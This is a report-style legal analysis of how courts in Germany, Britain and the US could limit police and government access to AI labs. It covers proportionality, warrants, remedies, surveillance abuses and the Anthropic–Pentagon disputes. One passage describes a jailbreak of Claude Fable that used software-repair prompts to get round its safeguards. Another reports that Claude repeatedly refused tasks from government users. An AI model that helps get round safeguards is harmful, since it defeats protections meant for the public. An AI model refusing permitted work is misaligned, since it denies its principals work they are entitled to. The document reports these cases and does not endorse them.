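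The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Trojaner II* (2025), a decision by Germany's constitutional court on police spyware, contains the usual version of the proportionality test. An intrusion must pass all four parts:

1. It must have a legitimate aim. Catching someone who stole model weights is one, but helping a rival company is not.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim. Tapping the sales team's phones would tell officials little about the size of a training run.
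3. It must be necessary, so no milder method would work as well. If a cloud provider's logs show who copied the weights, police don't need to hack an engineer's laptop to find out.
4. It must be worth its cost to people's rights. Hacking a researcher's phone might be the only way to learn who leaked a product's name, and still be out of all proportion.

The German judges dealt with the first three parts in a few paragraphs and decided the case on the fourth. This is common, because governments can usually name a good aim and explain why easier methods would not be enough.

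In the United States, a magistrate who finds probable cause and a specific enough description will normally issue an ordinary search warrant. The magistrate doesn't have to decide whether the crime is serious enough to justify the search. A search can also be reasonable even if it isn't the least intrusive one available, as the Supreme Court repeated in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010).

American courts sometimes weigh the harm of a search against its value. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), prosecutors wanted surgeons to remove a bullet from a robbery suspect's chest. They had probable cause to think it would be evidence, but the Supreme Court refused because the operation was risky and the prosecutors already had plenty of other evidence. An AI lab could cite this case against a search that might ruin months of training, although a judge may consider interference with a server less serious than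 surgery on a person.

### Germany's right to a secure computer

In 2006 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia allowed its domestic intelligence agency to search computers secretly over the internet. A journalist, a left-wing politician and three lawyers challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Provisions of the North Rhine-Westphalia Constitution Protection Act regarding remote searches* (2008), the court considered existing rights inadequate. The right to private communications covered messages in transit but not files stored on a computer. The protection of the home was not enough because officials could hack a laptop wherever it was.

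The judges therefore recognised a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. Officials may secretly enter a computer to monitor its use and copy its files only if facts point to a specific danger to an exceptionally important interest. Such interests are a person's life, physical safety or liberty, and public interests that, if threatened, would affect the foundations of the state or of human existence. The harm need not be imminent, as long as specific facts indicate that it is coming. A judge must normally approve the search, and officials must promptly delete anything they collect about the most intimate part of a person's life.

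The interest in stopping a model that was about to help someone release a deadly virus would easily be important enough. A judge would need facts about a particular project, so a general fear of powerful models would not meet the test. If even a small chance of AI killing everyone outweighed any intrusion, as people who think this could happen might argue, officials could hack every large lab permanently, and a judge would have no way to tell a good application from a bad one.

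*Trojaner II*, from June 2025, concerned criminal investigations. German police could install software on a suspect's device to read messages before encryption or after decryption, a method called source surveillance. The judges classed it as a very serious intrusion, for reasons that included these:

- It can capture everything the device sends over the internet. If the device backs itself up to the cloud, that may include years of old files.
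- It exposes people who merely write to the suspect.
- It defeats the encryption that people use to protect themselves.
- The software always changes the device to some extent, and officials could alter or delete data by accident or on purpose.
- The power gives officials a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired.

A judge who follows the last reason would consider the security of people outside the investigation. If police wanted to use a secret flaw in software that many AI labs run, the judge would weigh the danger to the other labs.

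Because the intrusion is so serious, the Bundesverfassungsgericht limited source surveillance of people's own devices to especially serious crimes. The maximum sentence largely determines which crimes qualify:

| Maximum prison sentence | Is the crime especially serious? |
|---|---|
| More than five years | Yes |
| Five years | Only if the interest it harms, the way people commit it and its consequences justify this |
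| Three years or less | No |

The facts of the individual case must be grave too. *Germany limits police spyware use to serious crimes* (Paganini, 2025) describes the threshold as a maximum sentence of "at least three years", but a crime with a maximum of exactly three years doesn't qualify. The judges struck down the power for a list of such crimes, including two export-control offences.

German law has a separate power, the online search, which lets police copy everything on a suspect's device. Three professional judges must order it. The Constitutional Court found this power unconstitutional too, but only because parliament had not named the secrecy of telecommunications among the rights it was restricting. The power stays in force until parliament rewrites it, according to heise online's *Constitutional Court*.

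Both sides could claim some success. heise online's *State Trojan ruling* reports that the justice ministry considered the rules "essentially confirmed" and that a police union was pleased. In a companion decision on preventing future harm, which Kemper quotes in a law journal, the judges let lawmakers base police hacking powers on either sufficiently serious crimes or acts that qualify as terrorism in the particular case.

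Under these rulings, a German judge might find it easier to approve surveillance of an AI lab's servers than of one researcher's phone. The right covers a computer that someone uses as their own and that could reveal a great deal about their life. A researcher's phone plainly qualifies, but a training cluster full of weights and logs probably doesn't. Where the right doesn't apply, the judges accepted a lower standard for reading messages.

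### Britain's double lock

Britain relies more on a "double lock", which requires a minister or senior officer, and then a Judicial Commissioner, to approve each warrant. The commissioner applies the principles that courts use to review government decisions, with particular care for privacy, rather than deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge in charge of the system, to reconsider.

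The commissioners rarely refuse warrants. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that supports the commissioners, records that they refused 8 of 3,036 targeted hacking warrants, about one in 380. They refused one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants and none of the 29 bulk hacking warrants. Refusals across all powers totalled 13. They also asked applicants for more information 93 times, and most of those applications succeeded, some after changes.

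The office regards these figures as a sign of good preparation and says applications show a consistently high understanding of the law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, speaks of "rigorous, independent scrutiny" in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*. Critics of the double lock regard it as a rubber stamp because the commissioners hear only the government's side and apply a fairly deferential test. Even if every request for information had ended in a refusal, the refusal rate would have been only about 1.5% of some 7,200 applications.

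The refusal rate can't settle this argument, because officials who expect a strict judge will drop their weakest applications, which may leave the judge little to refuse. The commissioners do sometimes reject a whole type of request. In 2019, for example, they refused several police applications to hack many people's devices under one warrant.

A greater weakness is that commissioners depend on what applicants tell them. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (July 2026) described "serious and systemic failures" at MI5 in a case where courts had received false evidence. Commissioners would be even less likely to spot a mistake in an application about an AI lab, because few judges know what a normal training log looks like. It would help to publish how often commissioners narrowed a warrant and how often inspectors later found errors in the application.

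### One warrant for a whole city

A judge cannot assess whether a warrant is proportionate without knowing whom it covers. Britain's intelligence agencies once hacked computers under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows warrants for "specified" property. The government argued that a single warrant could in principle cover every mobile phone in a British city, according to Privacy International's *Victory at the High Court against the government’s use of 'general warrants’*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted broad warrants of this kind in February 2016.

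Privacy International, a campaign group, first had to win a Supreme Court ruling in 2019 that ordinary courts could review the tribunal's decisions. It then won the main argument in the High Court, in *Privacy International and Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021). The judges relied on a 250-year-old common law principle against general warrants. They held that section 5 didn't override it, because Parliament must use clear words to take away a basic right. It must be possible to tell from the warrant itself which property officials may enter, without leaving the choice to them.

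The ruling has limited reach today because most hacking by British authorities now takes place under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, in which Parliament clearly allowed warrants that cover a group of people or a whole operation. But the ruling's reasoning is still useful for an AI case, because a warrant for "all computers used to develop dangerous AI" would leave officers to decide what counts as dangerous.

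A German local court ordered almost unlimited monitoring of the system that translates website names into network addresses. *DNS-Überwachung ohne Grenzen?* (Pappelbaum, 2025) puts the number of requests affected at 13 trillion. The constitutional court suspended the order in November 2025. Searching every cloud customer's activity for signs of secret AI training would create much the same problem.

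### What the judge would need in an AI case

A judge would first need someone to explain the application for access. British commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and engineers, chaired in 2024 by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. The panel joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and the National Crime Agency that year, and it plans to look more closely at AI and proportionality. An ordinary American magistrate has no such panel. An adviser could tell the judge, for example, that the police want 1.4 petabytes of complete checkpoints when a few gigabytes of logs would be enough. The adviser shouldn't work for the police or a competing lab.

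The warrant should name the account or machines, the dates and the question officials are trying to answer. Officials need much less data to check whether a training run exceeded the legal limit than to find out whether a model could design a weapon, which requires running the model.

Copying weights needs separate permission because of the risk of theft. Unless the case depends on how the model behaves, the judge could require officials to leave the weights where they are and record a digital fingerprint of them. If officials need a copy, the judge could allow a single encrypted one on a machine with no internet connection, and require a record of everyone who opens it.

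A deletion order should also cover any model that officials have trained on the seized model's answers, because the new model may reproduce some of the original's abilities. But if police destroy everything quickly, a defendant can't check the evidence, so a court could keep one sealed copy until the last appeal and require deletion of the rest. In *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found parts of that office's rules on keeping data unconstitutional.

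German law has some good rules for police hacking that a judge elsewhere could write into a warrant. Police must record which tool they used and when, which device they entered, any lasting changes they made and what data they took. They may make only necessary changes to the device, must have those changes reversed automatically at the end if possible, and must protect the tool against misuse by others.

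### Research, speech and journalists' sources

AI research is also a form of expression, and American law protects some parts of it more than others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It relies on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who was told by the government that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 a federal trial court sided with him and treated the program's source code, which people can read, as speech. Weights are harder to defend as speech because they mainly tell a computer what to do. The case ended without a binding precedent, so the question is still open.

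Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A law that classified such research as secret would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, which would be difficult for a paper about a more efficient training method.

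Unlike a ban, a police search of researchers' files leaves them free to publish, so the First Amendment doesn't prevent it. But in *Zurcher*, the student newspaper case, the Supreme Court told judges to apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when officials want material that the First Amendment protects.

Congress thought this too weak and passed the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally stops officials from searching for work that someone is preparing for a newspaper, book, broadcast or "similar form of public communication". They must use a subpoena instead, unless they suspect the author of a related crime or need the material to prevent death or serious injury. The Act can apply outside the press. In 1993 a federal court awarded about $51,000 to Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher, after Secret Service agents seized computers that held a draft book. The Act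 might also protect a researcher's unpublished paper, but no court is known to have decided this for an AI lab.

In Europe, journalists have clearer protection than scientists. German law bars online searches of people with a professional right to refuse to give evidence, a group that includes journalists but not scientists as such. British officials need a commissioner's approval to identify a journalist's source, and IPCO counted 106 warrant applications for that purpose in 2024.

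Employees at AI labs who worry about safety sometimes talk to reporters. A warrant for "all messages about the model's risks" could reveal who they are, even if the police were investigating a theft. The judge could exclude messages with journalists, or have an independent lawyer remove them before investigators see the rest. Draft papers and comments from outside reviewers deserve similar treatment, because researchers may stop putting criticism in writing if they expect the police to read it.

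### A suspected secret training run

Suppose a country made it a crime to hide a training run of more than 10^25 calculations, with a maximum sentence of five years. No country is known to have such a law. A former contractor tells police that a company has been training a model on 10,000 rented H100 chips for 30 days, while telling the regulator that the chips are used only to answer customers' questions. At full use, those chips would have done about 2.6 times the threshold number of calculations.

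The police could ask for any of five things:

| Option | Usefulness | Intrusion | Bystanders affected | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | High: chips rented, hours of use and who paid | Low if limited to usage and billing | Few, if limited to one account | The provider warns the company |
| Power records | Modest: show a large load but not its purpose | Very low | Other customers at the site, but only as part of a total | A false alarm |
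| Inspection | High: logs, code and answers from staff | Medium to high, because inspectors see trade secrets | Staff, and other customers in a shared building | The company deletes files before inspectors arrive |
| Wiretap | High for showing who knew, low for measuring the run | High | Everyone who talks to the targets, including families | Weeks of private conversation and no answer |
| Hacking | Potentially very high | Very high | Other customers on the same machines | A damaged run, disputed evidence or stolen weights |

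A judge should start with the cloud and power records. Detailed usage figures might reveal training, because training tends to keep chips busy day and night, while customer demand often falls overnight. If the records showed only 2,000 chips in use, the run would have stayed at about half the limit, and the police could drop the case without reading any messages.

If the records supported the contractor's account, an inspection would be the natural next step, because the logs should show what the chips were doing. A wiretap would make sense only if the police already knew the size of the run and needed to prove that managers had agreed to hide it. Even then, saved messages might be enough to prove the agreement.

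Hacking would normally fail the necessity part of the test because the cloud provider can supply the same logs more safely. It could pass if the provider was part of the scheme or the company had hidden the chips in its own building. The maximum sentence for the crime would also matter. If it were three years, German police couldn't use source surveillance on a manager's phone, however strong their evidence. If it were five years, lawmakers would have to justify treating the crime as especially serious.

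An American magistrate could reach a different result from the same facts, because police with probable cause could get a warrant to search the office or hack the company's servers without first trying the power records.

### When the police can't wait

Now suppose the contractor adds that the company will send the weights abroad tonight. The milder methods become less effective, because the weights would be gone before the police finished a week of studying electricity bills. An immediate search is then much easier to justify.

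Urgency is a weaker argument for hacking, because officers could need days or weeks to find a way into an unfamiliar system and test their software. Asking the cloud provider to preserve its data takes minutes and exposes nothing to the police. But that wouldn't stop the transfer, so officers would also need someone with legal authority to cut the connection or secure the machines.

All three countries let officials act first in an emergency:

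- In Britain, officials can start hacking under an urgent warrant before a commissioner sees it. The commissioner must decide within three working days, and after a refusal can order them to destroy what they collected.
- In Germany, a prosecutor can order source surveillance, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days.
- In the United States, police can enter a building without a warrant to save lives or prevent the imminent destruction of evidence. In a few kinds of emergency they can also start a wiretap, as long as they apply for an order within 48 hours.

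A judge reviewing such a case should ask when officials learned of the danger. If they had known about the transfer for a month, the emergency would be partly their own doing. The judge should also ask whether officials did more than the emergency required. Stopping the transfer may have been urgent, but copying the weights and reading the researchers' email probably were not.

A commissioner has three working days to rule on an urgent warrant, but someone can copy a model's weights in half an hour. A commissioner who refuses the warrant on the third day can make the police delete their copy, but can't recall one that has leaked. An urgent warrant should therefore let officers secure the weights where they are, but not copy them until the commissioner has ruled.

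## How can those affected contest access, and how have such powers been misused?

A judge who approves a search or a wiretap normally hears only from officials. The people affected can contest it later, if they ever find out about it.

### Remedies for a company, an employee and a bystander

| | Before access | During access | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena | Check the warrant, note what agents take, claim privilege | Seek the return of property, or the exclusion of evidence |
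| Employee | Hire a lawyer separate from the company's | Decline to answer questions | Challenge the use of evidence from their own phone or office |
| Bystander | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Sue or complain to a tribunal, if they learn of it |

A subpoena is the easiest demand to fight, because the company sees it before handing anything over. The company can ask a court to quash (cancel) it as unreasonable or oppressive. If the judge refuses, the company usually can't appeal until it has disobeyed and been held in contempt, which few companies want to risk.

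Agents with a search warrant don't have to wait while the company's lawyers object. Staff must not obstruct the agents, but needn't answer their questions. The company's lawyers represent the company, so an engineer who might be a suspect needs a separate lawyer.

A provider that receives a warrant for customers' data has time to object, but the objection may fail. In 2013 Manhattan prosecutors investigating disability fraud obtained warrants for 381 Facebook accounts, though they charged only 62 of the account holders. Facebook tried to quash the warrants and lost, and in 2017 New York's highest court held that it could not appeal.

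A defendant can ask the judge to exclude evidence from a search only if officials invaded the defendant's own privacy. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working for the US tax authorities arranged for someone to take a banker's briefcase while the banker was at dinner, and photographed its documents. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use them against one of the bank's customers because the theft had violated the banker's rights, not the customer's. A lab's manager would have the same difficulty excluding messages that agents took illegally from a colleague's phone.

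The federal wiretap law's rule for excluding unlawfully obtained evidence covers phone calls and spoken conversations, but not email or chat. To exclude emails or chats, defendants must rely on the Fourth Amendment, whose exclusionary rule has an exception for searches made in good faith. American courts also rarely exclude unlawfully obtained evidence from civil cases, such as California's suit against OpenAI.

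Anyone harmed by a wilful breach of the federal wiretap or stored-data laws can sue the United States for at least $10,000, but they first have to know about the breach. When a wiretap ends, the court must normally notify the people named in the order within 90 days, but it can choose whether to tell others whom officials overheard.

### Surveillance that nobody can prove

If a court has forbidden a cloud provider to tell its customer about a demand, only the provider can object. It has less reason to object than the customer, since a legal challenge costs money and the data belongs to somebody else. Yahoo resisted a forerunner of Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages from American companies, and the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, and its name stayed secret until 2013.

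People who merely suspect surveillance have trouble challenging it in American courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged Section 702. They spoke regularly to the sort of foreigners the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel abroad rather than discuss sensitive matters by phone. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they had no standing, or right to bring the case, because they couldn't show that interception of their own messages was "certainly impending". It also ruled that they couldn't gain standing by spending money to avoid something that might never happen. The four dissenters thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that courts are willing to act on.

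The majority said that courts could still review the law, since prosecutors had to tell defendants when evidence came from surveillance under it. But prosecutors had not been doing so, and the Justice Department began sending such notices only in late 2013.

Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, could not prove that he had been under surveillance. Russian law required mobile networks to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights heard his case anyway and unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. The court considers whether the surveillance law could reach the person complaining, then whether domestic remedies are effective. If they are ineffective, anyone the law could reach may complain. Otherwise, the person must show that their own situation puts them at risk of surveillance.

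An AI researcher who often writes to colleagues at Chinese labs might well pass the European test, but would probably fail in an American court unless prosecutors brought charges and disclosed the surveillance.

### Outside lawyers in closed hearings

Since 2015 the US surveillance court has had to keep a list of at least five outsiders with security clearance, mostly lawyers, who can argue before it. The court normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. They advise the court and don't represent the target. In a routine application to monitor one engineer, the judge will usually hear only from the government.

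The FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in preparing one of them. An outside lawyer could have pressed the FBI harder, but might not have caught the omissions, because the missing facts were in the FBI's own files.

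Anyone can complain to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal without paying a fee or proving that surveillance took place. The tribunal can inspect the authorities' files. When it sits in secret, it can appoint an independent barrister, called counsel to the tribunal, to make the arguments the complainant would have made. The barrister can't discuss the secret evidence with the complainant, who might have been able to explain it. If the tribunal finds unlawful surveillance, it can cancel warrants, order officials to destroy records and award compensation. Otherwise it usually says only that it has not ruled in the complainant's favour, which could mean that there was no surveillance or that it was lawful.

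In 2013 Amnesty International's American branch lost in *Clapper* because it couldn't prove that its messages had been intercepted. In 2015 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal told Amnesty International that GCHQ had kept its intercepted messages for too long. In December 2024 the tribunal found that police had unlawfully spied on two journalists in Northern Ireland while trying to identify a source, and awarded each £4,000. That sum is unlikely to deter a police force, but the journalists did learn that they had been spied on.

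### The FBI's searches of Americans' messages

The best-measured misuse is the FBI's improper searching of the Section 702 database. A surveillance court opinion made public in May 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches. In one, an analyst looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, though only eight had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. Staff also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. A separate opinion described improper searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

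The FBI then changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. It also required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. According to the intelligence agencies' annual figures, the FBI used about 3 million search terms connected to Americans in the year to November 2021, 119,000 the next year, 57,000 the year after and 5,518 in the year to November 2024.

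These totals include lawful searches, and well over half of the 3 million came from one investigation in which the FBI was looking for possible victims of foreign hackers. Even without that investigation, the totals fell sharply. But they include only what the FBI recorded as searches, and the filtering tools that a surveillance court judge criticised in March 2026 may have let staff look up Americans without adding to the count.

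### Spyware against journalists and politicians

Some governments buy phone-hacking tools from private companies. The best known is Pegasus, from Israel's NSO Group, which can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime.

In 2024 Poland's justice minister reported that the previous government's services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were probably legitimate targets. But researchers had found that Krzysztof Brejza's phone had been hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored text messages from the phone. Polish courts had to approve this kind of surveillance, but some judges have said the applications didn't mention Pegasus.

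The head of Spain's intelligence agency told members of parliament in 2022 that the agency had hacked 18 people in the Catalan independence movement with a judge's approval. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, had counted at least 65 people targeted or infected with spyware, so many of the cases remain unexplained. In Greece, a journalist and the leader of an opposition party were both targets of the spyware Predator. The intelligence service had also tapped both their phones, but the government denied using Predator.

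Technology companies sometimes have a better chance in court than the victims of spyware. WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO over attacks on about 1,400 users, and in 2025 a California jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. An AI lab that found spyware on its staff's phones might have a similar claim against the seller, but suing the government that used it would be much harder.

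### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

Governments can also pressure an AI company through contracts and trade rules. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military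 contractor could do any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company could not access a model once the Pentagon was using it. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

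The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

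Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons: Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a think tank that favours the Pentagon's position similarly argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the armed forces.

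The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of the 2018 law on supply-chain risks, which covers acts such as sabotage and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a system. The majority decided that manipulation needn't involve bad intent. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier excluded.

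The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It doesn't explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. It is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying the same model.

The California ruling was still in force when the appeal was decided, so the wider ban remained blocked while the designation under the 2018 law stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

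### Eighteen days of controls on Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to stop all foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards that involved asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The report behind the order had come from Amazon. Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic shared it with, said the government's response seemed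 "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government's case is that it had to act quickly, because waiting weeks for a hearing would have been reckless if foreign hackers could have used Fable to break into American systems. Officials used an existing power and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had by then trained new filters that it said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time, though they would also block a larger number of harmless coding requests.

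Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but criticises the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and denying the company due process. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear, fair process set out in statute. Challenging the order in court would have been difficult because the export-control statute exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The company could have raised constitutional objections, but it is not known to have sued.

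The order came less than four months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the evidence that it was a second punishment is weak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved partners, which suggests a wider worry about hacking. But because the letter gave no reasons, neither Anthropic nor the public could check whether the order was a punishment.

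### Could a government keep the weights for itself?

A search warrant lets police copy a model as evidence, but not use it for their own purposes. A president who wanted to seize a model openly would need authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. The government would also have to pay for any model it took.

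A secret copy of a model's weights is harder to prevent, because the lab still has the original and may not notice. If an agency kept the weights after an investigation, it could run the model without the lab's safeguards or train it further for hacking or surveillance, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out. There is no public evidence that a Western government has done this.

Governments have less reason to steal models while companies are willing to sell them, since a customer can do much of what a thief could. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its ban on mass surveillance. Its only protection was the contract, which the Pentagon then tried to change. Government pressure on suppliers is therefore a more immediate danger than theft, although governments would be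 more tempted to steal models if every leading lab refused their terms.

Access could also help officials punish critics. A search for stolen code might turn up an engineer's draft essay attacking the administration. Officials could then cancel a contract or revoke a security clearance without prosecuting anyone, and the engineer might never learn why.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Dividing powers between agencies helps when one of them goes too far on its own, but much less when the president gives the order. After Trump's post about Anthropic, the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, and the federal personnel agency began cutting off Claude the same day. The Treasury and the State Department followed without a security finding of their own. The courts were a more effective check on the Anthropic ban. The division is also blurred in AI testing. Bullock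 notes that the NSA leads the voluntary programme that examines models' hacking abilities, and the NSA is itself a hacking agency.

Reviewers could count the FBI's improper searches because each had left a record, and officials had to explain their reasons. A log is much less useful if the people whose actions it records can change it, or if a new tool doesn't write to it. When a model is seized, the log should record each time someone runs or copies the model, and a court or an independent body should hold a duplicate of the log.

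Someone independent of the agency has to audit those logs, and an auditor the president can dismiss at will offers little protection against misuse the president wants. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it with one member and unable to start new inquiries. That May the FBI closed the internal office that had audited its Section 702 searches.

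**Whistleblowers.** An early version of the FRONTIER Act protected AI employees only if they reported a breach of federal law, according to Bullock. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, which matters because training a dangerous model may be legal. Both proposals mainly concern employees who report their company to the government. They would do less to protect an engineer who discovered that the government was misusing the company's model, especially if the engineer was under a secrecy order. Intelligence staff can go to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees, but they risk prosecution if they give classified information to a reporter.

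Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches in 2024 largely because Section 702 was about to expire and its supporters needed votes to renew it. An expiry date is weaker if the power can outlast it, as Section 702 has under existing court orders. Short limits on individual orders may work better. The Fable controls had no published end date, and the Pentagon's designation was permanent. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, wants Congress to settle such disputes by setting clearer limits on what the government may do with data and AI. Congress could, for example, make an emergency order against an AI company lapse after 14 days unless officials gave the company their reasons and persuaded a judge to extend it.
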